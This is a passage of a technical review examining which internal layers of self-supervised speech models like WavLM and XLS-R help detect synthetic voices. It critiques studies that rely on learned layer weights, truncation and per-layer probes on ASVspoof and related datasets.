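# Which Internal Speech Representations Separate Real from Synthetic Voices

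## How speech models are used to detect synthetic voices, and how researchers look inside them

Synthetic speech detection means deciding, from a recording alone, whether a person spoke the words or a computer generated them. It is also called audio deepfake detection or anti-spoofing. The word "spoofing" comes from speaker verification, where a forged voice can fool a system that checks identity by voice, such as one a bank uses to verify callers. Researchers call recordings of real people "bona fide" speech, forged recordings "spoofed" speech, and each system that produces forgeries an "attack".

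Most recent detectors contain a large speech model, a neural network trained for general use on hundreds or thousands of hours of unlabelled audio. Although none of that audio was marked as real or fake, a small classifier attached to the model's internal activity can often separate the two, so that activity must differ between human and synthetic voices. Researchers are running a growing number of experiments to find out what the difference is and where in the network it occurs.

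### How a computer makes a voice

Spoofed speech comes mainly from two techniques, text-to-speech (TTS) and voice conversion (VC). TTS generates speech from written text, and VC alters a recording of one speaker to sound like another while keeping the words. *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection* (Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang, 2024) points out that attackers can also combine the two by feeding the output of a TTS system into a voice converter.

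*ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes 17 such systems in detail. One of the text-to-speech systems extends Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser from Google. A network trained to recognise speakers first turns a few seconds of the target's voice into a single vector. A second network takes the text and this vector and predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the voice should have in each frequency band from moment to moment. A program called a vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a waveform. An older type of system in the same collection, labelled A04, instead joins short snippets of recorded speech, each running from one speech sound into the next, and smooths each join over one pitch period. Its output is therefore recorded human speech with joins between the snippets.

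The voice converters vary just as much. A05 encodes the source speaker's spectrum into vectors that should carry the words but not the speaker's identity, decodes them with a vector for the target speaker, and generates a new waveform with a vocoder. A17 uses the same kind of conversion network but filters the original waveform instead of generating a new one. A06 changes the speech frames and leaves the pauses as they were.

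Synthetic voices need not share any physical trace. A vocoder leaves marks only in the sound it generates, and a system that joins snippets of speech leaves seams instead. Experiments are needed to determine whether speech models still represent something common to all synthetic voices.

### From waveform to score

A typical detector now has a front end (the speech model), a pooling step and a back end (the classifier). In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) built nearly the simplest possible version. Its input is up to four seconds of audio, or 64,000 numbers at 16,000 samples per second. The front end, WavLM Base, starts with a stack of convolutions (filters that slide along the waveform), which condenses the audio to one vector, or frame, per 20 milliseconds. A four-second clip therefore gives about 200 frames. Twelve more layers follow, and each outputs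 a new version of every frame as a vector of 768 numbers.

Elabid and Arar pool the output of a single layer by averaging it over time, which reduces the whole clip to one vector of 768 numbers. In a variant, they append the standard deviations, which doubles the vector's length. A two-layer classifier then maps the pooled vector to a score. Averaging discards the order of the frames and reduces a 50-millisecond glitch to a small shift in the mean.

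*Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (El Kheir, Samih and colleagues, 2025) combines all layers in a weighted sum, with weights learned in training, and uses two more complex back ends. One pools with attention, learning how much each frame should count towards the mean and the standard deviation. The other is AASIST, a network that treats stretches of time and bands of frequency as nodes in a graph and learns which nodes to relate to each other.

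Both studies keep the speech model frozen, so training changes only the back end and any layer weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the speech model as well. It usually gives fewer errors, but it makes the model's internal representations harder to interpret, because training on real-or-fake labels may have created whatever researchers find there. Freezing the model avoids this problem, but most working detectors use fine-tuned models, so findings about the frozen network may not apply to them.

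### How the speech models learn

Studies in this area often use four speech models: wav2vec 2.0, XLS-R, HuBERT and WavLM. Each consists of convolutional layers followed by a transformer, and is trained to infer hidden parts of the audio from the rest.

In wav2vec 2.0 the task is a multiple-choice test. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, hide about 49% of the frames, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. A side module translates each frame into a code from a learned inventory of at most 102,400 codes. For every hidden frame the network must pick out the true code from a line-up that also holds 100 wrong ones. The loss for a hidden frame *t* is

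$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q} \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where *c<sub>t</sub>* is the transformer's output at that frame, *q<sub>t</sub>* the true code, *Q<sub>t</sub>* the line-up of 101 candidates, sim the cosine similarity of two vectors, and κ a constant, 0.1. A network that found all candidates equally similar would have a loss of ln 101, about 4.6, and a perfect one would come close to zero. The wrong codes come from other hidden frames of the same recording. Speaker and microphone are therefore the same for every candidate and give little help in choosing; it pays to work out which sound belongs at that moment. (Nothing stops the network from encoding the speaker too, and it does.)

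XLS-R uses the same method at a larger scale. Babu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained networks of 0.3 to 2 billion parameters on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. About 372,000 of those hours are recordings from the European Parliament.

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) replaces the line-up with ordinary classification. Before training, the k-means clustering algorithm sorts the frames into 100 groups by simple acoustic measurements. The network then learns to predict the group number of each hidden frame. The researchers cluster the frames again, this time into 500 groups using vectors from the trained network's sixth layer, and train once more on these better targets.

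In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) keep HuBERT's objective but mix noise or a second voice into less than half the length of some recordings. The network must still predict the group numbers of the original speech, so it has to separate the main speaker from everything else. This favours information about voices and background that HuBERT's task does not require. The larger WavLM models were trained on 94,000 hours of audio, including podcasts and YouTube, while the Base version in Elabid and Arar's detector was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks.

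None of these objectives requires the model to distinguish human speech from machine speech. If a frozen model separates real from spoofed speech, it does so as a by-product of learning to predict sounds.

### Layers, heads and neurons

A transformer layer takes the sequence of frame vectors and updates each of them in two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between frames. From every frame vector *h<sub>i</sub>* an attention head computes three shorter vectors, a query *q<sub>i</sub>*, a key *k<sub>i</sub>* and a value *v<sub>i</sub>*, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The head's output for frame *i* is then

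$$\tilde{h}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

with *d* the length of the key vectors. Put in words, frame *i* receives a blend of the values of all frames, and those whose keys match its query count most. (WavLM adds a term for the distance between the two frames.) The large version of wav2vec 2.0 has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so 384 heads, and every head has its own matrices and can gather its own kind of information.

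The second step, the feed-forward block, handles each frame separately. In the large model it expands the frame's 1,024 numbers to 4,096, passes these through a function that suppresses negative values, and shrinks the result back to 1,024. Each of the 4,096 intermediate numbers is a neuron. A neuron becomes active when the frame vector points in a particular direction, and it adds a fixed pattern to the frame in proportion to its activity. The large model has 98,304 neurons in total. Both steps add their result to the vector they received, so information from early layers can reach much later layers.

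### The equal error rate

A back end gives each recording a score, and recordings above a chosen threshold count as real. Raising the threshold rejects more real voices but accepts fewer fakes. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real voices rejected equals the share of fakes accepted.

In an example with ten recordings, the five real ones score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five fakes score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

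| Threshold | Real voices rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.45 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.65 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The rates meet at 0.45, and the EER is 20%. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%. Values above 50% sometimes occur, and they mean that the detector tends to score fakes as more genuine than real voices.

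Finding the threshold for the equal error rate (EER) requires the correct answers. A detector can reach 5% on each of two datasets but need a different threshold for each, so no single setting would work for both. The EER also treats accepting a fake and rejecting a real voice as equally bad. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), which describes the latest edition of the ASVspoof challenge, instead uses a weighted sum of the two error rates as its main measure. The weights are based on the assumptions that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake does ten times the harm of rejecting a real voice. Rejections of real voices get a weight of (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9, relative to 1 for accepted fakes, because real voices are much more common. Research on the internal representations of speech models still mostly uses the EER.

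### Three datasets

Most of the experiments use one or more of three collections of English speech.

| | ASVspoof 2019 LA | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the real speech | VCTK, a studio corpus | Audiobooks read by volunteers | Public recordings of celebrities and politicians |
| Speakers | 107 | 1,922 | 58 |
| Training set (real / spoofed) | 2,580 / 22,800 | 18,797 / 163,560 | none |
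| Development set (real / spoofed) | 2,548 / 22,296 | 31,334 / 109,616 | none |
| Test set (real / spoofed) | 7,355 / 63,882 | 138,688 / 542,086 | 19,963 / 11,816 |
| Attacks in the test set | 13, of which 11 new | 16, none in the training set | unknown |

LA stands for logical access, meaning the fake enters the system as a digital signal rather than being played through a loudspeaker. The training and development sets share six attacks, A01 to A06, and the test set has A07 to A19. Li and colleagues count all 13 test attacks as unseen, but the dataset's documentation lists 11, since A16 and A19 reuse the algorithms of A04 and A06. The speakers differ between the sets, but all recorded in the same hemi-anechoic chamber (a room that absorbs most echo), so a low EER here is evidence that a detector handles new algorithms but hardly any evidence that it handles new recording conditions. The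 real recordings also have longer silences at the start and end than the fakes, which a detector can use to score well without detecting synthesis.

ASVspoof 5 is much larger and messier. Volunteers recorded speech on whatever equipment they had, and contributors tuned the development and test attacks against stand-in detectors. Some test attacks also include an adversarial filter designed to make a detector or speaker verification system fail. Much of the test audio has passed through a codec such as mp3, and the organisers trimmed the non-speech from both ends of the test recordings. No attack appears in more than one set, but according to the organisers' list, seven of the 16 test attacks build on a system from the development set. Anyone who trains or tunes a detector on the development data has therefore already used closely related attacks. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their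 detection* (2026) adds that crowdsourcing makes it harder to be sure of the labels' quality and provenance.

Some of the real voices in ASVspoof 5 may also be familiar to pretrained models in a way the fakes are not. The real speech comes from the English part of Multilingual LibriSpeech, and XLS-R's pretraining data include 44,000 hours of that corpus. The large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM were pretrained partly or wholly on audiobooks from the same source, the LibriVox project. The challenge rules forbid overlap between pretraining data and the test set, and the organisers removed test speakers who also appear in the older LibriSpeech corpus. Researchers running probing studies outside the challenge have to control for this overlap themselves.

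In-the-Wild has no training set and is used only for out-of-domain testing, which means testing on recordings from a different source than the training data. Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, cut the fakes from 219 public video and audio files whose uploaders advertised them as deepfakes, then searched for real recordings of the same people with similar background noise, emotion and length. That gave 17.2 hours of fake and 20.7 hours of real speech, in clips of 4.3 seconds on average. They trained twelve detectors on ASVspoof 2019, none of them with a pretrained speech model. One detector's EER rose from 1.2% on the ASVspoof test set to 37.2% on In-the-Wild. One configuration reached 91%, which means it tended to score fake clips as more real than real ones. The dataset doesn't record which systems made the fakes, so errors can't be broken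 down by attack.

### What the layers contain

Studies unrelated to spoofing give some idea of which layers of these models hold which information. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, found that acoustic properties were easiest to recover from the early layers, while information about speech sounds and words peaked in the middle. They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the weighted combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly. The follow-up, *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022), applied the method to several models and showed that the pretraining objective affects where this information is found. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark with a compatible pattern, in which the top layers worked best for speech recognition and the bottom layers for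 speaker verification.

Later work found that speech models only partly follow a progression from sound in the early layers to language in the late ones. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on every layer of eleven models to predict speaker identity, gender, pitch, tempo, energy and emotion. Pitch followed the expected progression, as it was easiest to predict from the convolutional output or the first transformer layer in all eleven models. Tempo was easiest to predict from layers 9 to 11 of the 12-layer models, and emotion was about equally easy to predict from every layer. Speaker identity mostly peaked early and then faded, but in some of the larger models it became easier to predict again in the final layers, where the progression would leave only linguistic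 content. Chiu and colleagues describe energy as an early-layer property, but in HuBERT Base its best layer was the eleventh of twelve.

These peaks should be interpreted with some caution. The test set has only 200 recordings, so each recording accounts for half a percentage point and neighbouring layers can swap ranks by chance. Pitch, tempo and energy had only three levels each. The classifiers used averages over time, which hide anything that depends on order.

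The general findings suggest that vocoder artifacts in spoofed speech would be easiest to detect in the early layers, and unnatural rhythm in much higher ones. Which layers are more useful could therefore depend on the attack.

### Four ways of asking

Researchers put four kinds of question to a speech model, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

Researchers most often ask whether a property can be read from a speech model's internal vectors. They train a probe, a small classifier, on the frozen vectors and test it on new recordings. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information in an accessible form, though part of the success may come from the probe's own ability to learn. Control tasks with random labels can measure that ability.

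Researchers can also check whether a neuron's activity, or the position along some direction in a layer, correlates with measurable properties such as pitch or loudness across many recordings. A correlation can suggest what the neuron or direction represents, but if two properties rise and fall together in the dataset, this method cannot tell them apart.

An attribution method divides the model's score for a recording among moments or frequency bands in the recording, or among the model's internal components, to show how much each contributed. Each method has its own rule for dividing the score fairly, so two methods can give different results for the same recording.

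Another method is intervention, in which researchers set a head's output to zero or to its average, or erase a direction from a layer, and measure how much the EER changes. Of the four methods, this comes closest to showing cause, though a damaged network may fail for reasons unrelated to the component's normal role.

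## Learned layer weights and whether they show which layers matter

To find which layers of a speech model are useful, researchers can train a detector that takes the output of every layer and learns one weight for each. They then rank the layers by weight. El Kheir and colleagues did this with six speech models and ten test sets and concluded that the lower layers matter most. Their experiments with shortened models partly support that conclusion. The weights are weaker evidence, because a layer can receive a large weight for reasons unrelated to its usefulness.

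### One weight per layer

The six frozen models are the small and large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, with 12 and 24 transformer layers. (The large wav2vec 2.0 is the multilingual XLS-R.) For every frame, the detector adds up the layer vectors *h<sub>l</sub>* in proportion to their weights *w<sub>l</sub>*:

$$h_{\text{final}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l h_l, \qquad w_l = \frac{\exp(a_l)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \exp(a_k)}$$

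*L* is the number of layers, and *a<sub>l</sub>* is a raw number that training adjusts together with the back end. The formula on the right, a softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Each *a<sub>l</sub>* starts at 1, so each of a small model's 12 layers starts with a weight of 1/12, or 8.3%. If training raised one layer's raw number to 2 and left the others alone, that layer's weight would rise to 19.8% and the other eleven would fall to 7.3% each.

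The weights probably stay fairly close together. El Kheir and colleagues trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, and Adam rarely moves a parameter by much more than the learning rate in one step. One pass through the 25,380 training recordings of ASVspoof 2019 in batches of 32 takes 793 steps, so a layer's raw weight can move by about 0.08 per pass. After five passes, the most favoured layer could have about 2.2 times the normalised weight of the least favoured one, but not much more. El Kheir and colleagues show the normalised weights as heatmaps, where a strong contrast can represent a modest difference.

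They trained each model with both the feed-forward back end and AASIST, three times each with different random seeds, and averaged the results. The ten test sets go well beyond studio English:

- ASVspoof 2019 LA, and two sets from ASVspoof 2021 that add telephone transmission and audio compression
- two rounds of ADD 2023, a Mandarin challenge
- HABLA, which has Latin American Spanish
- PartialSpoof, in which only a segment of each fake recording is synthetic, used once with its own training data and once with Chinese training data
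- CtrSVDD, a collection of singing
- SceneFake, in which the voices are real and only the background is altered

### Where the weight went

In the small models, layers 1 to 6 received the most weight on all datasets and with both back ends. Averaged over the datasets, layers 1 to 4 had the highest weights. The large models spread their weight more widely. Layers 2 to 13 contributed most, with a peak around layers 4 to 7.

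The exception was PartialSpoof, where the large models shifted weight towards layers 12 to 21. El Kheir and colleagues suggest that detectors rely on the transitions between real and synthetic segments, which sound disfluent, and that higher layers represent disfluency better. For the other datasets, they suggest that generators leave artifacts in narrow frequency bands or short stretches of time, which lower layers capture. The weights are compatible with both explanations but don't show that either is correct.

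Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, repeated the analysis with different models and training data. They froze six models and trained a back end on ASVspoof 5 that learns two weights per layer, one to decide which frames to attend to and one for the content it takes from them. The weights varied only moderately between layers. In wav2vec 2.0 Base, both sizes of WavLM and MMS (a multilingual speech model with a billion parameters), the layers with the highest weights were roughly those that also worked best alone. In XLS-R and in BEATs, a model for general audio such as sound events, high layers received substantial weight although intermediate layers worked best alone.

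Serrano and colleagues also report that validation error fell to almost zero very quickly during training. The validation recordings came from new speakers but used the same eight attacks as the training set. When a task is that easy, many combinations of layers solve it, and training does little to favor the ones that would also work on new attacks.

### Keeping only the first layers

El Kheir and colleagues then kept only the first 2, 4 or 6 layers of the small models and the first 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 layers of the large ones, and trained new layer weights and a new back end on what remained. This is a better test of which layers matter than reading the weights, because it measures errors.

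On ASVspoof 2019 LA, HuBERT-small with the feed-forward back end had an EER of 0.44% with six layers and 0.63% with all twelve. The test set has 7,355 real recordings, so the twelve-layer version wrongly rejected about 14 more of them. The gap is small, but all six combinations of small model and back end did better with six layers than with twelve, both on this test set and on the compressed deepfakes of ASVspoof 2021.

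On SceneFake, by contrast, WavLM-small with the feed-forward back end had an error rate of 4.07% with six layers and 2.44% with all twelve, a 40% reduction. HuBERT-small did better with six layers on the same data (3.25% against 4.33%), so the upper layers don't always help with altered backgrounds. On PartialSpoof, the large models did better with all 24 layers than with any shortened version, with both back ends. This agrees with the learned weights, which had shifted towards the upper layers on this dataset.

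El Kheir and colleagues recommend 4 to 6 layers for small models and 10 to 12 for large ones, based on average error. Small models with 4 or 6 layers had lower average error than the full model. Large models did slightly better with 12 layers than with all 24, and slightly worse with 10 (18.37% against 17.97%). But these averages include the two ADD 2023 sets, where the detectors failed, with EERs of 54% to 74% for the small models and 45% to 70% for the large ones. An EER above 50% is worse than chance, which means the distinction the detector learned in training was reversed in the test recordings. The layer weights from that training show which layers separated ADD's training data, but they are hardly evidence of which layers detect synthetic speech.

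The ADD test recordings are hard, partly because they include fakes that other contestants built to fool detectors. The challenge paper, *ADD 2023* (2023), reports that the 49 submissions to this track averaged a weighted error of 49.94%, but the best team reached 12.45%. In *When depth is redundant*, Tran, Lolive and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned XLS-R on the English ASVspoof 2019 data with added noise and got errors of 18% to 29% on the same two ADD rounds.

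The table below gives El Kheir and colleagues' averages over all ten sets next to averages recalculated from their results without ADD 2023.

| Models | Layers kept | Average EER, ten sets | Average EER without ADD 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 22.68% | 12.69% |
| Small | 4 | 21.01% | 11.03% |
| Small | 6 | 20.98% | 10.49% |
| Small | 12 (all) | 21.74% | 10.99% |
| Large | 4 | 23.22% | 13.55% |
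| Large | 8 | 18.98% | 9.69% |
| Large | 12 | 17.78% | 8.52% |
| Large | 24 (all) | 17.97% | 8.26% |

Without ADD 2023, the large models do slightly better with all 24 layers than with 12, which reverses the published order. The small models still do best with six layers, but about four fifths of the remaining advantage over the full model comes from WavLM-small on the telephone recordings of ASVspoof 2021, where its errors ranged from 21% to 40% and it was a poor detector at every depth. HABLA contributes nothing to the comparison either, as its EER stayed between 9.8% and 10.2% for every model, back end and number of layers. (Tran and colleagues mostly got 1.7% to 3.5% on HABLA, so something other than depth probably set that floor.)

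The truncation experiment suggests that the first half of these models does about as well as the whole, and that using fewer than four layers of a small model, or fewer than eight of a large one, usually reduces accuracy. This is useful for building faster detectors, but it doesn't establish that the upper layers lack the information needed for detection, because El Kheir and colleagues never trained a detector on the upper layers alone. Single-layer tests do, and in one of them, *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), the most accurate layer of XLS-R was the nineteenth of 24.

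### Why a large weight need not mean an important layer

The weights multiply vectors that can differ greatly in size. Suppose one layer outputs vectors of length 10 and another outputs vectors of length 1. With equal weights, the first layer dominates the sum. For both to contribute equally, the second needs ten times the weight, about 91% against 9%, and anyone who saw only the weights would think the second layer was far more important. The feed-forward back end of El Kheir and colleagues normalises its input, but only after the detector has added the layers together, which is too late to correct for their differences in scale.

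*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024), which compares 33 models on 15 speech tasks, reports that the last layer of the large wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM models has very small values and receives an extremely large weight. In wav2vec 2.0, that layer holds little useful information. The learned weights both rescale the layers and select among them, but only the selection is relevant to which layers matter.

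To correct for this, the same study brought all layers to the same scale before weighting them. It then compared the weights with each layer's performance on its own, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.39 for recognising speech sounds, 0.49 for identifying speakers, 0.37 for recognising emotions and 0.71 for removing noise. For voice conversion it was −0.69, so the layers with the most weight tended to perform worst. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports a somewhat higher average correlation of 0.66 over ten pairs of task and model. In that study, a generic measure of how much word information a layer contains, computed without training on the task, predicted performance much better, at 0.90. Neither study covers synthetic speech, but both use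 the same kind of weighted sum as El Kheir and colleagues.

Neighbouring layers also have similar outputs. If layers 4 and 5 output nearly the same vectors, then giving them weights of 20% and 0%, 0% and 20%, or 10% each produces nearly the same sum and score. Training therefore doesn't favour any one split, and the split it reaches depends on small chance effects.

Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024), in *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, measured this similarity in wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM models that had learned to recognise 35 spoken words. In each model they found two blocks of similar layers, one covering the first two thirds to three quarters of the stack and the other the last four or five layers. They could delete 25% to 42% of the layers without retraining and keep 95% of the original performance. Performance collapsed when they deleted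 a whole block, or in WavLM Large, just half of the first block. Most of the layers that El Kheir and colleagues compare therefore probably belong to the same block. However, Dorszewski and colleagues used fine-tuned models and a different task, and the blocks could look different in frozen models that process spoofed speech.

If the split between similar layers is arbitrary, the weights should change when the same detector is trained again. Xiao and Vu (2026) tested this in *Layer-Wise Decision Fusion for Fake Audio Detection Using XLS-R*, with frozen XLS-R and ASVspoof 2019. They trained a detector five times with one softmax weight per layer, changing only the random seed. Each run relied on a few layers, which differed from run to run. El Kheir and colleagues report averages over three seeds, which would smooth out this variation and make the pattern look more stable than it is across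 individual runs.

Xiao and Vu also built a detector with steadier layer weights. It gives each layer its own small classifier, which learns a point that represents real speech and scores a recording by its similarity to that point. The detector then takes a weighted sum of these scores instead of the layers' vectors, so differences in scale between layers matter much less. Over five runs, it fairly consistently put high weights on layers 4 to 8 and 18 to 21. The high weights on layers 4 to 8 fit the claim that lower layers matter most, but those on layers 18 to 21 contradict it. The detector's EER on In-the-Wild was 7.52%, compared with 10.97% for the ordinary weighted sum.

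Even stable, correctly scaled weights would show at best where the detector picked up the evidence, not where in the network it arose. Each layer adds to the vectors it receives, so a detector that puts its weight on layer 9 could be using a vocoder trace that layer 2 had already made easy to read. Similarly, a weight on layer 1 may reflect what the convolutions extracted, because El Kheir and colleagues' sum starts at the first transformer layer and leaves out the convolutional output.

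### Removing layers one at a time

A more direct check is to remove a layer from a trained detector and see whether errors increase. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) does this with MOSAIC, a detector that uses attention to choose among layers 6 to 18 of a frozen WavLM-Large. MOSAIC handles both synthetic speech from ASVspoof 2019 LA and replay attacks, in which an attacker plays a recording of the real speaker through a loudspeaker.

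MOSAIC computes 152 conventional acoustic measurements from the recording, such as irregularities in vocal fold vibration, phase statistics and the energy in different frequency bands. It divides them into six groups and turns each group into a query. Each of the thirteen layers, pooled over time, supplies a key and a value. The resulting six-by-thirteen table of attention weights shows how much each group draws on each layer. Unlike the softmax weights above, these weights change with the recording, but researchers interpret them in the same way.

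The classifier receives the output of the attention step, a vector of 128 numbers, alongside the plain average of the thirteen layers, a vector of 512 numbers that bypasses the attention step.

Won first tested whether the attention table is stable by resampling the test recordings 200 times and recomputing it. The average rank correlation between the resulting tables was 0.993, and the most attended cell was the same in all 200. Most of the attention went to layers 6 to 8, which fits the earlier reports that lower and middle layers matter most.

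He then set one layer at a time to zero in the keys and values, measured how much the EER rose, and compared the increases with the attention each layer had received. For replayed audio the rank correlation was +0.62 (*p* = 0.03), so removing layers with more attention tended to raise the EER more. For synthetic speech it was −0.28 (*p* = 0.35), which is not evidence of a relationship. Although the attention weights were almost perfectly stable, they were informative about which layers mattered only for replayed audio.

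The contrast is striking, but each correlation is based on only thirteen points, one per layer. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for replay and −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech, so the true values could be much closer together than the estimates. The intervals should be wider still, because neighbouring layers overlap and the thirteen points aren't fully independent.

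Won also trained only one model, with the random seed fixed at 42. The resampling shows that the table hardly depends on which test recordings go into the average, as expected with thousands of them, but it does not test whether a second training run would produce the same table. Xiao and Vu's experience with softmax weights is a reason to doubt that it would. Won lists a comparison across seeds as future work.

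The most serious problem is that when Won removes a layer from the attention step, that layer still reaches the classifier through the plain average, so the experiment measures only what the layer contributes through attention. Won points out that neighbouring layers can also make up for the missing one, so the measured effects are probably too small. He proposes removing adjacent layers in blocks, which would deal with the neighbours, but a full test would also have to cut the path through the plain average. Setting a layer's key to zero also leaves the layer in the attention calculation. By the formula Won gives, the layer still gets a share of the attention but contributes nothing through it, which dilutes the contribution of the other layers.

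In another experiment in the same paper, Won set the whole output of the attention step to zero, leaving the classifier with only the plain average of the layers. The EER rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed audio but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech, with improvements on ten of the thirteen attacks. It fell most for A10, the hardest attack for MOSAIC, dropping 2.65 percentage points from 8.95%.

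MOSAIC therefore detects synthetic speech better without its attention step. The layers that receive the most attention are then unlikely to be the ones whose removal from that step hurts most, so the correlation of −0.28 is about what one would expect. Layers 6 to 8 may still be important for detecting synthetic speech, because the classifier may be using them through the plain average. The experiment shows that a detector can produce sharp, highly reproducible layer weights for a component that makes its decisions worse.

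Won's result also has limited bearing on El Kheir and colleagues' claim. MOSAIC doesn't use layers 1 to 5 of WavLM-Large, so it can't be used to test whether the lowest layers matter, and its attention weights depend on acoustic measurements that the simpler detectors don't use. The corresponding test for a softmax-weighted detector would be to set one weight to zero, rescale the others and measure the EER without retraining, then repeat this for groups of neighbouring layers and for several seeds. This would take little compute, since the speech model stays frozen and only the weighted sum changes.

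## Testing one layer at a time, and why studies name different best layers

Training a separate classifier on each layer avoids the problem with learned weights, because the layers are not summed together. Each layer gets its own error rate, which researchers can use to rank the layers. Three groups have done this for WavLM Base, and between them they name layers 4, 5, 7 and 11 as the best. They used different recordings, pooling methods, probes and ways of choosing the best layer, but their experiments overlap enough to test most of these differences as explanations for the disagreement.

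### A linear probe on every layer of WavLM Base

Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, froze WavLM Base and tested its thirteen outputs separately, from the convolutional output (layer 0) to the last transformer layer (layer 12). They reduced each layer to its mean and standard deviation, which gives 1,536 numbers per recording, and trained one linear classifier per layer on them. Each classifier multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results, so it scores recordings along a single direction in that layer's features.

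The researchers trained on the eight attacks in the ASVspoof 5 training set and tested on the eight new ones in the development set and the sixteen new ones in the test set. The error rate generally fell in deeper layers. Layer 11 had the lowest EER on both sets (3.33% on development and 6.07% on test), and layer 12 did slightly worse, with 7.3% on test.

These totals combine attacks with very different EERs. Four of the development attacks (A09, A10, A14 and A16) had EERs near zero from the middle layers onward. A12, which joins snippets of recorded speech, had an EER of up to about 80% in the early layers, far worse than chance, and about 5% in the late ones. Because the snippets are recorded speech, they may contain little that an early layer can detect as fake, and the irregularities may lie in how the snippets follow each other.

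Three test attacks were harder to detect in the late layers, where their EERs exceeded about 30%, than in the middle ones. A22 is a variant of the speech synthesiser ToucanTTS, A24 uses speech recognition technology to synthesise speech, and A28 is a pretrained copy of the synthesiser YourTTS. Mallat and colleagues suggest that these systems produce a natural voice quality but leave traces in the spectrum or the rhythm, which middle layers represent better. They did not measure these attacks' voice quality, so this is a guess. The development set also contains attacks built on ToucanTTS and YourTTS, but choosing a layer on that set did not ensure good detection of the related test attacks. With a different mix of attacks, the best layer could easily have been different.

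Seven more test attacks use an adversarial filter. A18, A20 and A23 use Malafide, which its makers tune to raise a detector's score for the fake. A27, A30, A31 and A32 use Malacopula, which makes a speaker verification system rate the fake as closer to the target speaker. The EER for these attacks was above 20% at every layer. In the full paper, Mallat and colleagues conclude that the filters remove the detectable traces. But in a two-page version of the study, they say that the traces may still be there, and that noise designed to fool one detector may fool their probes too.

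The EERs for single attacks seem inconsistent with the overall EER. If an attack has an EER above 20%, any threshold that rejects fewer than 20% of real voices accepts more than 20% of that attack's fakes. The overall threshold at layer 11 rejects 6.07% of real voices, so it should accept more than 20% of the fakes from each of the seven filtered attacks. If the sixteen attacks are about equally common, those seven alone bring the share of accepted fakes to at least 8.75%, and A22, A24 and A28 raise it to about 14%. At the EER threshold, that share should be 6.07%. Either some attacks have far more fakes than others, or the two sets of figures come from different calculations. The overall figure is at least plausible, since Serrano and colleagues got 6.9% on the same test set with the same frozen model and a stronger back end.

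### Searching 8,191 combinations

Mallat and colleagues also tried all 8,191 (2<sup>13</sup> − 1) combinations of the thirteen outputs. For each one, they joined the pooled vectors end to end and trained a linear probe on the result.

| Layers | Development EER | Test EER |
|---|---|---|
| 11 alone | 3.33% | 6.07% |
| 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 2.06% | 6.1% |
| 6, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 2.16% | 7.16% |
| 6, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 2.02% | 7.25% |
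| All thirteen | 4.59% | 8.08% |

The combination with 6.1% improves on using all the layers, but it does no better than layer 11 alone, which needs a fifth of the input.

They also write that they chose the combinations on the development set only. That rule would select layers 6, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which have a development error of 2.02% and a test error of 7.25%. The difference between 2.02% and 2.06% is about 13 of the 31,334 real development recordings. On the test set the order reverses, and the gap grows to about 1,600 of 138,688 real recordings. Such small differences in development error don't show which combination is better, and among 8,191 attempts some will have a low development error by luck.

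### Projection-weighted canonical correlation

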